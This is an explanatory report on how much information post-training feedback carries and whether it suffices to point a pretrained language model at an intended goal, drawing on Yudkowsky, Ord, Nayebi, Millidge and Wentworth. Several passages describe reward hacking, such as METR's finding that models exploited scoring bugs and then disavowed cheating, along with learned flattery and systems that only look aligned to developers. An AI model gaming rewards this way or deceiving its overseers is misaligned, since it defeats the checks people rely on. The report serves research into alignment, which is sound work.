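# How many bits of feedback are needed to point a pretrained model at a goal

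## The question and its unit of measurement

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, they run trillions of tokens of existing text through the network and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which can continue many kinds of text, such as a legal brief or a recipe, but has no particular tendency to be useful. Post-training covers all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers show the model good answers, compare its answers or score them, and adjust the weights accordingly.

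Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in pretraining and then on about 2.3 million demonstrations and 200,000 comparisons, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

People disagree about whether that much feedback can determine what such a model tries to do. Some think it cannot, because the feedback contains too little information to specify goals as intricate as the ones the model's developers have in mind. Others reply that it doesn't need to, because the model learned the relevant concepts in pretraining and the feedback only has to select one. A third group grants that selection may take little feedback, but worries that the feedback fits several similar concepts equally well, so nobody knows which one the model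 ended up with.

### What counts as feedback

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, describes the now usual order of training. After pretraining comes "midtraining", which belongs with pretraining because it is the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. Then come supervised finetuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, each of which uses a different kind of feedback.

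Supervised finetuning uses demonstrations: a person or another model writes a good answer to a prompt, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. This works much like pretraining on different text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) put a small Olmo model through all of these stages, and in supervised finetuning trained it only on the assistant's side of each conversation.

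In preference tuning, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a large part of why the method works is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but training commonly uses only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records which one was less wrong.

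In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from a program that checks a sum or from a second model trained to imitate raters. The model typically gets one number for a whole answer, however long it is.

Developers also write principles down. Lambert describes the instructions given to paid raters as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A developer can instead give such a document to a model and have it make the comparisons. The document may contain a lot of information, but training passes on only the part that shows up in the examples, comparisons and scores that people or models produce under it, unless the developer also trains on the document's text.

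### Knowing a value and acting on it

Much of what people write is about what they want, resent, admire or forgive, and a network cannot predict such text well without some understanding of these things. So a base model presumably knows a lot about human values before it receives any feedback, though it may not act on that knowledge.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models reached impossibly high scores on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When the evaluators asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they understood what users wanted.

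*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) looked for a similar gap with 15,000 questions. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families were right 88.7% of the time on average when told to pick the option that best fits a given value. Their accuracy fell when they were told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. This is weaker evidence than METR's, since the drop may show only that the models are bad at impersonation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has a tighter design. A model judges what somebody else ought to do in a scenario, then acts in a matching scenario of its own, and the software logs the action. The paper, citing work by Reblitz-Richardson on the same models, describes moral understanding as a broad product of pretraining, and refusal as a thin control from post-training that draws on a narrow part of that understanding.

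John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* uses a thought experiment to show what knowledge alone lacks. A simulation of some people, accurate down to the last molecule, would contain their values, because it would predict everything they do. But nobody could use it as a guide to those values without a way of picking them out from the rest. The essay calls this "pointing" and treats it, rather than learning, as the hard part.

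In a language model, a concept is a distinction that the model already represents and can use, such as "honest" or "approved by the rater". Pointing the model at a concept means making that concept govern what the model tries to do.

This report uses "goal" loosely, and a goal need not be an explicit objective that the network looks up and maximises. *Alignment By Default* also allows for this in an aside. If what the user wanted predicts a coding assistant's choices in an unfamiliar situation better than what would pass the tests, then the user's wishes are its goal in this sense. Different concepts may govern a model in different circumstances, in which case the question of how much feedback is needed to point the model arises separately for each circumstance.

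### Bits and priors

A bit is the information that halves the possibilities. To find a number between 1 and 8 takes three well-chosen yes/no questions, because 8 halves to 4, then 2, then 1. The options need not be equally likely. To select an option of prior probability p takes

log₂(1/p) bits,

which for p = 1/8 gives 3, as it should.

The prior here is how readily the model would adopt each candidate concept before receiving any feedback. It depends on pretraining, since a concept that appears often in text is easier to build on than an obscure one, and on the training method. It does not depend on an observer's beliefs about the model or its training.

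Suppose the intended concept has a prior of one in a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.9, so the feedback has to supply about 20 bits. A yes/no label supplies at most one bit, and it does so only if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Identifying the concept therefore takes at least 20 labels, even if each one splits the remaining probability in half.

Raters make mistakes, and mistakes cost bits. If 10% of the labels are wrong, at random, each label carries at most 1 − H(0.1), where

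H(0.1) = 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47

is the uncertainty that the errors put back. That leaves 0.53 bits per label. Dividing 19.9 by 0.53 gives a minimum of about 38 labels.

The figure of 38 is a minimum, far below 200,000 comparisons. Real feedback can easily require many more labels, because nobody chooses prompts to split the candidate concepts evenly. If concepts that hold 99% of the remaining probability agree on the verdict, even an error-free label provides only about 0.08 bits on average, and 20 bits at that rate would take about 250 labels. If all the remaining concepts agree, no number of such labels provides any information. The figure of 38 also assumes that errors are random. If every rater falls for the same kind of flattery, the labels will be consistent but will select a different concept from the one the developer wanted.

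The one-in-a-million figure is only a round number for the example. A prior a thousand times smaller adds only 10 bits, so one in a billion takes 30. A concept that the model lacks altogether could take far more. Feedback would have to build it piece by piece, and if a full description of it ran to several million bits, its prior could be as low as 2 to the power of minus several million, and the feedback would have to supply all of those bits. Much of the disagreement about how much feedback is enough is really disagreement about the prior, p, which can't simply be read off the weights.

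### Four quantities that share a name

People who argue about whether a little feedback can do a lot tend to talk about "information" or "how much the model changed". These phrases can refer to four different quantities, and a small value for one is little evidence about the others.

One measure is the information in the feedback, meaning the most that the labels could carry. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per answer. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a case with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 answers to each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. Demonstrations carry far more because every token holds information, though much of it may concern wording unrelated to the task.

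The model does not keep everything it receives, either. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured what stayed behind in an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. At equal accuracy, training on demonstrations stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and training on rewards about 57. (These figures leave out whatever the adapter learned about the task in general.)

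Another measure is the length of the shortest set of instructions that, given the base model, would turn the old behaviour into the new. This can be much shorter than the dataset used to teach the change. A million sample replies in French, for example, can be reduced to the instruction "reply in French". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines this measure exactly for tasks, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. No procedure can compute that length in general, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on it.

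Then there is the number of weights changed, which depends heavily on the training method. Ordinary finetuning may move every weight in the model. LoRA, the common kind of adapter, freezes each weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices,

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor, so that training only has to find the entries of A and B. In the maths example from Thinking Machines, the smallest possible LoRA had 3 million weights, almost ten times as many as the feedback had bits. The adapter had room to spare, and its size gave no hint of how much it had learned.

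The distance between old and new behaviour is the last of the four. Its standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let the new model answer a prompt many times, and for each answer work out how many bits likelier it was under the new model than under the old one (a negative number if it was less likely). The average is the divergence:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · log₂( new(y) / old(y) )

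The sum runs over all possible answers y, and new(y) and old(y) are the probabilities the new and old models give to y. If the old model replied to some prompt in French one time in 1,024 and the new model always does, with the relative probabilities of the French replies unchanged, the divergence is 10 bits. If the old model already replied in French half the time, the divergence is 1 bit, even though "reply in French" describes both changes equally well.

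Trainers often reduce the reward by a small multiple of the KL divergence, to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started. The multiple was 0.01 in the reinforcement-learning (RL) runs of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. Distance in behaviour does not closely track distance in weights. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour, especially in large models.

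One experiment shows how much the four can differ. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) further trained a post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, using only pass/fail rewards. They went through the set three times and sampled four answers to each problem each time. This produced 90,000 rewards, so at most 90,000 bits of feedback.

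The paper's smallest successful adapter had 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, so the change to the model can be described in at most 208 bits, plus the code that applies it. Training set only those 13 numbers, but fixed matrices spread their effect across the model's own weight matrices, so practically every entry in them shifted a little.

Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Counting only whether each answer was right or wrong, that change in behaviour is a KL divergence of about 0.11 bits per answer. The full divergence is at least this large, because the wording and reasoning may have changed too. The starting point is uncertain, however. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% and the 13-number version 91.8%, which would make the right-or-wrong divergence only about 0.01 bits per answer.

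The 20 bits in the one-in-a-million example specified which concept would come to govern the model. None of the numbers above measures that, because a maths score is almost no evidence of it. One adapter might make the model aim at correct answers and another at whatever the checker accepts. Both could fit in 208 bits, and they would earn the same rewards as long as the checker made no mistakes.

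## The view that the feedback is too small

The pessimistic argument is that human values are too complicated to fit into a small amount of feedback, and that leaving out one part can ruin the result. On this view, the model's prior determines whatever the feedback leaves open, and pretraining shaped that prior for predicting text. Part of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on the details of any particular model.

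### A large target that is easy to miss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued well before anyone built a large language model that the goal takes a lot of information to specify. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine can't take instructions in English, so he specifies the outcome as a large distance between his mother and the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body clear of the building.

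The owner could add a condition against explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Each such condition rules out only a disaster that somebody thought of. The owner also cares about his mother's health, whether the rescue traumatises her and, to a lesser extent, the family dog. He can't know in advance which of these will matter, because that depends on how the machine gets her out. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

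Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, in this case all the judgments a person would make. Yudkowsky grants that this length is finite, since brains are finite, and claims only that it isn't small. He doesn't estimate it in bits, which is a serious gap because the argument depends on comparing it with the amount of feedback.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, objecting to people who read it as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the complexity of those values matters because of what one has to get a system to want. So the fact that base models have learned a great deal about what people value does not refute the essay.

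The second premise is that a near miss may be worth very little. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes a mind that has almost every human value except boredom and so might spend the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience. He also describes a mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it actually has. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, compares this to getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they meant to call.

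Yudkowsky says that several single omissions would each ruin the future, not that every omission would, which is a more careful claim than the phone number suggests. His examples also concern minds that control the whole future and push their goals to the limit. A coding assistant that puts slightly too much weight on passing tests writes somewhat worse code, and its users complain. The fragility premise is therefore much stronger for systems that nobody can correct later than for a product that its maker retrains every few months.

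### What a limited number of labels can single out

Suppose the feedback consists of n yes/no labels. These can come out in 2ⁿ ways. Fix everything else about the training run, including the base model and the random numbers, and each pattern of labels leads to exactly one trained model. At most 2ⁿ different models can therefore result, however clever the training method is. (Choosing later prompts in the light of earlier labels doesn't change this, since the run still depends only on the labels.)

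Now suppose the developers might have any one of K goals in mind, all equally likely, and that each goal needs a different model. Training can succeed for at most 2ⁿ of them, so the chance of success is at most

2ⁿ / K.

With 10 labels and a million goals, the chance of identifying the right goal is about 0.1%. Each missing bit halves the chance. If the goal took 10 million bits to specify and the feedback supplied 5 million, the chance would be at most one in 2 to the power of 5 million, which is effectively zero.

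Everyone agrees that pretraining makes some goals more likely than others. The resulting prior settles whatever the feedback leaves open. Pessimists worry because nobody selected this prior to make the intended goal easy to adopt. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text well, which requires it to represent honest people, flatterers, swindlers and fictional villains accurately.

The argument requires only that the prior give the intended goal too little probability for the feedback to overcome, not that it be biased against that goal in particular. The arithmetic alone doesn't show that the probability is this low, because a goal with a long description may still have a high prior in a network that has already learned most of the description.

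### Counting the bits in feedback

A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit. Raters often use five-point or eight-point scales, which could carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits or log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but training usually keeps only which answer the rater preferred. The 200,000 comparisons used for Olmo 3 in 2025 therefore supplied at most 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, which is about the size of a 4,000-word plain text file.

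Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat this calculation for those companies' current models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown. He estimates that a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000, with deliveries over perhaps six weeks.

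Some developers have a rater or a program pick the best of n answers. Each choice carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a pair, 4 for sixteen answers and 10 for 1,024. The same number limits how far selection can move the model's behaviour. An answer can win only if the model wrote it at least once in n tries, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single try. If old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of any answer y before and after selection, then new(y) ≤ n · old(y), so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old can't exceed log₂ n bits. Getting 20 bits from a single selection would take about a million answers, while 20 well-chosen comparisons between pairs could in principle supply the same 20 bits.

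For pass/fail rewards, one verdict carries at most H(p) bits of information on average, where p is the model's success rate and H is the same formula as for rating errors, with p in place of 0.1. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, because the verdict is then almost always a fail and easy to predict.

In one large run, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on demonstrations. Thinking Machines counted 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That is about 5.3 million episodes (complete attempts), which provide at most 5.3 million bits of pass/fail feedback, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

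The true figure is probably lower. If a question has a single correct final answer, at most one of the different final answers the model proposes can be right, so the 16 verdicts are not independent. That leaves at most 17 possible patterns of verdicts, or about 4.1 bits per question instead of 16. If all of R1-Zero's questions were like this, the ceiling would drop to about 1.4 million bits. Most of that information was about which solutions were correct, with very little about how the model should behave towards anyone.

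Pretraining on thirty trillion tokens of plain text, at about four characters per token and eight bits per character, comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bits. That is almost 200 million times the ceiling for R1-Zero.

Demonstrations are the weak point in this accounting. If each of Olmo 3's 2.3 million demonstrations carried only 100 bits, they would carry 230 million bits in total, more than a thousand times as much as the comparisons. A pessimist can answer that most of those bits concern facts and phrasing, and that demonstrations written by another model also pass on that model's habits, whether or not the developer wanted them. Both points seem fair, but they change the complaint from too few bits overall to too few bits about the goal, which a count of total bits can't show.

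### Ord and Patel on reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per unit of computation in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, so an untrained network can learn up to 16 bits from each token of text. Once the network knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. For most of pretraining, the network can predict so much from context that Ord estimates each token adds only about 3 bits of new information. Even at that rate, 30 trillion tokens would supply 90 trillion bits.

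In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer before it receives any feedback. Ord assumes that 10,000 tokens is a reasonable length for an early model's reasoning, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the rate by another factor of a hundred. Overall, he estimates a thousandfold to millionfold loss of information compared with pretraining.

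To explain why reinforcement learning still works as well as it does, Ord guesses that it produces depth without breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually got in the way of learning another. He expects language models to improve mainly on what developers reward them for, with fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere. Ord is writing about abilities, but if the same were true of goals, a model rewarded for honesty in customer service might be no more honest when it writes a research report. That would be a worse problem than slow learning. Whether goals do behave this way is an empirical question that we can't settle by counting bits.

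Ord's main concern is how much text the model has to write for each verdict. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also asks how much information each verdict provides. He compares verdicts with supervised learning, in which the network is shown the right answer and so gains log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it had given to that answer.

| Chance that the model produces the right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass/fail verdict |
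|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel thinks a linear scale is misleading because it makes the two methods look evenly matched, with the verdict carrying more information than the answer when the success rate is above 50%. Experience with pretraining suggests that every tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much computation as going from 1% to 10%, and a model that starts near zero would spend nearly all of its training at success rates where verdicts carry almost no information. Learning at those rates is also erratic, because most batches of attempts contain no success and an occasional batch contains one.

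Suppose a developer wants a model to point out, unprompted, mistakes in its own finished work, but the model does so only once in 100,000 opportunities. Rewarding this behaviour will teach the model almost nothing, because it almost never occurs. The developer has to make the behaviour more common, through demonstrations or more pretraining on suitable text, before rewards can have much effect.

### How much the ceilings can rise

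Some of these limits come from the way developers currently give rewards. If a checker marks each of 1,000 steps in a solution right or wrong, the feedback can carry up to 1,000 bits instead of 1, but Lu (2025) points out in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* that somebody has to work out how much credit each step deserves. A finer score can also carry more bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few of them.

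Individual verdicts can also carry much more or less information than the average. At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.014, for an average of 0.08 bits per verdict. A verdict that confirms a one-in-a-million answer carries 20 bits, as much as the earlier example needed to select a concept. The average bit rate is still low, because the model would need about a million attempts to find such an answer. But a person who can demonstrate the rare answer directly gives the model information that verdicts could provide only after about that many attempts.

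A developer can also get more labels by having an AI system do the rating, which makes it possible to collect ten million comparisons using only computation. But if the judge is a fixed model that applies a fixed document of principles, its labels can't contain more information about the developer's wishes than the document and the judge already do. Additional labels help the trained model recover that information more exactly. Where the document leaves a case open, the judge relies on its own pretraining.

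Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, so a training method with a higher limit may still teach less. Bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is useful for almost nothing.

### Nayebi's lower bounds

The figures so far are upper limits on how much feedback can convey. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead proves how much communication some kinds of agreement require. The paper treats alignment as a conversation and makes no assumptions about neural networks or training methods.

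*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work, describes the model, which has M objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, and N agents, some human and some artificial. Each objective depends on a task that can be in any of D distinguishable states. The agents may start with different priors, and they exchange messages until their expectations about every objective differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes they are fully rational, cooperative and unlimited in computing power, so any remaining difficulty can't be due to stupidity or malice.

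Even these agents need, in the worst case, a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M · N² · log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives, M, doubles the number of bits required. Nayebi reads this as a proof that aligning a system to "all human values" is intractable, but that reading depends on M being enormous. For one person and one AI system (N = 2), a thousand separate objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the expression comes to about 27,000 bits, well below the ceiling for Olmo 3's comparisons. The true bound includes a constant factor that could raise or lower this figure, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a thousand values are not, by themselves, too many. The extreme case in the summary has a separate objective for every state of the world.

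The number of states, D, is more worrying, and Nayebi thinks it is the bigger obstacle in practice. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the interaction needed grows in proportion to M · N² · D. A task described by just 100 yes/no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, as language models do, the interaction needed can grow exponentially in D when rare events matter. Nayebi concludes that large state spaces make some reward hacking unavoidable, meaning that a system will sometimes score well in ways its developers didn't want, because no feasible amount of interaction covers every rare case.

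These worst-case results show that some combinations of priors and objectives take this much feedback to agree on, but they leave open whether human values are among them. So much feedback is needed when a verdict about one state gives little help with the next. Human judgments are usually more orderly. Someone who objects to a lie in one business letter will object to similar lies in most others, and a learner that has picked up this pattern doesn't need to ask about each letter. The bounds support the pessimistic view most strongly where values are irregular, for instance where people agree about one set of situations and disagree about another that looks much the same.

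Nayebi doesn't think the situation is hopeless and recommends a smaller target. A coding agent, for example, doesn't need to solve ethics. For wider use, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task well. No amount of success at the task can make up for a breach of the first four. Nayebi can therefore accept the pessimists' premise about the complexity of values, because this approach avoids the need to transmit them all.

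In the LessWrong discussion of Nayebi's summary, one commenter objected that human values might be large, complex and fragile, yet almost entirely deducible from the pretraining data, given the right pointer. Post-training would then only have to supply the pointer. A reply defended the bound on the grounds that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and building something it can index means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bits are needed at one stage or the other. The next reply agreed ("Obviously so") but added that 30 trillion tokens hold about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, so some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

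Pretraining doesn't remove the lower bound on total communication, but the pessimistic argument is about feedback, which can be a small part of a huge total. The objection to that argument still requires the pretraining text to have narrowed the possible goals to a manageable number of candidates that includes the intended one. If a million equally likely candidates remain, identifying the intended goal takes about 20 bits. We can't tell from the size of the text corpus whether the number of candidates is a million or much larger.

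### Why a few bits can go a long way

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge published a reply to the argument from low bandwidth. He says he at first found Ord's reasoning convincing and was then puzzled by the continued success of reinforcement learning. By his account, reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. Pretraining achieves practically nothing in ten steps. If the number of bits determined progress, pretraining should achieve more in those ten steps than reinforcement learning does.

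Millidge's explanation is that the ratio of signal to noise is what matters, and that for the rewarded task this ratio may be far higher in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In pretraining, the network is trained to predict every token, and most of what it learns from a token is irrelevant to any given task, so it is noise for that task. A reward carries one bit or less, but all of it concerns whether the model succeeded.

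Millidge offers a test case in which a developer takes the answers where the model succeeded and trains on them as demonstrations, token by token. This supplies many more bits than a verdict on each answer, from much the same text, so by the number of bits alone it should work far better. Millidge says it works less well in practice. He gives no measurements and labels the essay speculative, so the comparison should count as an informed observer's report.

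Millidge explains the speed by comparing training to a descent through a landscape with valleys inside valleys. Noise in the pretraining signal keeps the network bouncing across the entrances to the narrower ones. When developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, each adjustment becomes smaller and the network's predictions improve suddenly, within hundreds or thousands of steps. He thinks reinforcement learning does something similar for a single task, because its cleaner signal lets the model drop into a valley it was already close to.

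Millidge accepts the bit count, so he thinks rewards suffice only when the base model is already close to the goal, meaning that the required change takes few bits. Nobody could teach a network English through pass/fail verdicts alone. Older game-playing systems started from nothing and had to learn everything from rewards, which is why they needed so much practice to learn what a person picks up in minutes. Developers put so much effort into midtraining because it makes successes common enough for rewards to work on and reduces how much the rewards have to change the model.

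Millidge's reply shows that we can't infer a small effect from a small number of bits, but it doesn't show that adopting an intended goal is a small change. There is good evidence that a small change is enough for solving maths problems, including the experiment in which Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, but the claim about goals needs separate evidence.

His argument also assumes, as he states in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. This is reasonable for an arithmetic problem with a known answer. For goals, it is the point in dispute, because a reward for good conduct is nearly always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants. Every bit of such a reward may carry information about the proxy, but it carries information about the intended goal only where the two agree. If raters reward flattery, a few bits teach the model to flatter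 as effectively as they would teach it the intended goal.

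## The view that feedback only has to select an existing concept

People who think a little feedback can be enough generally accept the bit counts. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining leaves a model with usable concepts of what people value.
2. It takes few bits to pick out a concept the model already has, however many it would take to describe that concept from scratch.
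3. Training tends to build on what the model already has, in preference to making something new.
4. So a small amount of feedback is enough to make the intended concept govern what the model does.

The argument's defenders rely on different premises, and John Wentworth, who gave the fullest early version, thought it would probably fail in practice.

### Describing a goal with and without the model

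K(goal) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a goal, which is what Yudkowsky meant when he called human values complex. K(goal | model) is the length of the shortest program that produces evaluations based on the goal when it can read and run the trained model. As a rough analogy, the text of a long novel runs to millions of bits, but a shelf mark of a few characters is enough to find it in a library that owns the book, and a longer novel doesn't need a longer shelf mark.

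One way to describe a goal from scratch is to describe the model first and then say where in the model to find the goal, so

K(goal) ≤ K(model) + K(goal | model) + c,

where c is a small constant. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up to 112 billion bits to write down. That leaves plenty of room for a goal that takes 10 million bits from scratch and only a few dozen given the model. If the model has ten million concepts, for example, and somebody has numbered them, naming one takes log₂ 10,000,000 ≈ 23 bits.

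The inequality allows K(goal | model) to be much smaller than K(goal) but doesn't guarantee it. If the model lacks the concept and has nothing useful to build it from, K(goal | model) may be nearly as large as K(goal).

A small K(goal | model) also doesn't guarantee that training will find the goal quickly. The number of bits the feedback has to supply depends on the prior, p, and a short description makes p large only if training favours concepts that are easy to describe in the model's own terms. This is why the argument needs its premise about reuse. Rival goals can also have descriptions that are almost as short. Given a concept of what people value, "the opposite of what people value" takes only a few more bits to describe.

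### Wentworth on natural abstractions

A program that extracts people's values from Wentworth's molecular simulation might be long, because it has to find the people among the molecules and then work out what they want. He points out in *Alignment By Default* that trees raise the same difficulty, since a molecular simulation of a forest contains the trees but nothing in it corresponds simply to "tree". Yet researchers have found that neural networks trained only to predict contain single neurons, or directions in the activity of a few neurons, that respond to trees. This happens across different designs and datasets, so Wentworth doubts that it is a quirk of one kind of network.

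His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each cell in a tree doesn't affect anything a distant observer could predict, because noise in the air between them wipes out that information, but the tree's height and species may still matter. A network of limited size can't carry every detail through its calculations, so it has to use summaries. Different networks arrive at similar summaries because the world determines which details survive at a distance.

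Wentworth thinks human values could be such a concept, even though evolution assembled them from unrelated heuristics. He argues that trees are also biologically messy, and "tree" is still a good summary. He takes "human" to be a natural abstraction and human values to be one component of it, as a branching pattern is of a tree. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, end up with a simple embedding of human values (a simple way to read them off the system). Much of his doubt is about whether natural abstraction applies to properties of things as well as to things themselves, and some is about whether it is the right framework at all.

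He later complained that almost everyone had missed a subtlety. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are, because cultures differ more over values than over what counts as a tree. The goal might then be a combination of many existing concepts. A weighted list of 100 concepts out of ten million, with 8 bits for each weight, would take about 3,100 bits. This is still far below the 200,000-bit ceiling for Olmo 3's comparisons, but training would have to assemble the combination rather than select a single existing concept.

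One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* restated its thesis in terms of learning theory. In this version, learning from observations first reduces the number of labels needed if labels are scarce, observations are plentiful, and the rule behind the labels is simple relative to the process behind the observations. The reviewer was confident that somebody could make this rigorous, but added that some labels would still be needed.

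Another reviewer gave the example of a stranger who shares no language with you and points to two power outlets in turn. You can safely conclude that they mean power outlets rather than places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although the two examples fit both equally well. But the reviewer doubted that anybody would want a powerful system to pursue the prominent concept of human values, because a model trained on text will learn what people mean when they talk about values, which is contradictory and full of displays of virtue. That concept differs from what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, which the reviewer admitted they wouldn't recognise from ten examples.

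### Feedback that is good enough but not too good

A simple embedding only makes pointing possible. Wentworth imagines a second learner that does the pointing. It trains on data about what people want and can use everything the pretrained network has learned. In a language model, the second learner is the same network in post-training.

Any such data is a proxy, so the learner can predict it in two ways. It can model the process that produced the data, including the raters' haste and blind spots. Or it can use the concept of human values that it already has, which will get most of the labels right. The second method produces the intended goal, and Wentworth describes it as using a model of human values as a proxy for the proxy. It requires data good enough to suggest human values but too poor to reveal how the developers collected it, and he warns that such data may not exist.

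Some invented numbers show how it could. Suppose that the concept of human values takes 20 bits to select and predicts 95% of the labels, while an accurate model of the raters takes 1,000 bits and predicts all of them. Suppose also that training settles on whichever gives the shortest total description of the labels, including the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A 5% error rate costs about 0.29 bits per label, so for n labels the totals are:

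| What the model uses to predict the labels | Total bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it guesses) | n |
| Its concept of human values | 20 + 0.29n |
| A model of the raters | 1,000 |

The concept of human values beats guessing after about 28 labels, and the model of the raters overtakes it after about 3,400. Training picks the intended concept between those two numbers, and feedback beyond the higher one makes the outcome worse. Olmo 3's 200,000 comparisons would be far past that limit.

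The upper limit exists only because the raters' errors follow a pattern. If the errors were random, no model of the raters could predict them, and there would be no limit. The limit would be much lower if pretraining had also made the raters' habits easy to represent. If representing them took 30 bits instead of 1,000, training would favor the model of the raters after about 35 labels. Pretraining on a lot of text about how people rate things may well make their habits this easy to represent.

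Wentworth expects most training objectives to fail, because even a little data will distinguish them from human values. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what they want. This selection process has the same flaw, since it favors systems that look right to the developers. He thinks this kind of deception, which the system need not intend, is the main way the plan would fail. Given a simple embedding, he puts the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of a simple embedding gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He puts the chance of success at perhaps half that over the long run, when aligned systems would have to help design their successors.

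### Where Wentworth's doubts lie

In a passage from his 2023 research plan, quoted by a commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth argued that if different minds trained in the same environment converge on the same concepts, it shouldn't in principle take many bits of optimisation to make a network pursue what people want. He gave this roughly a 10% chance of working, even though he expected the part about natural abstractions to hold up.

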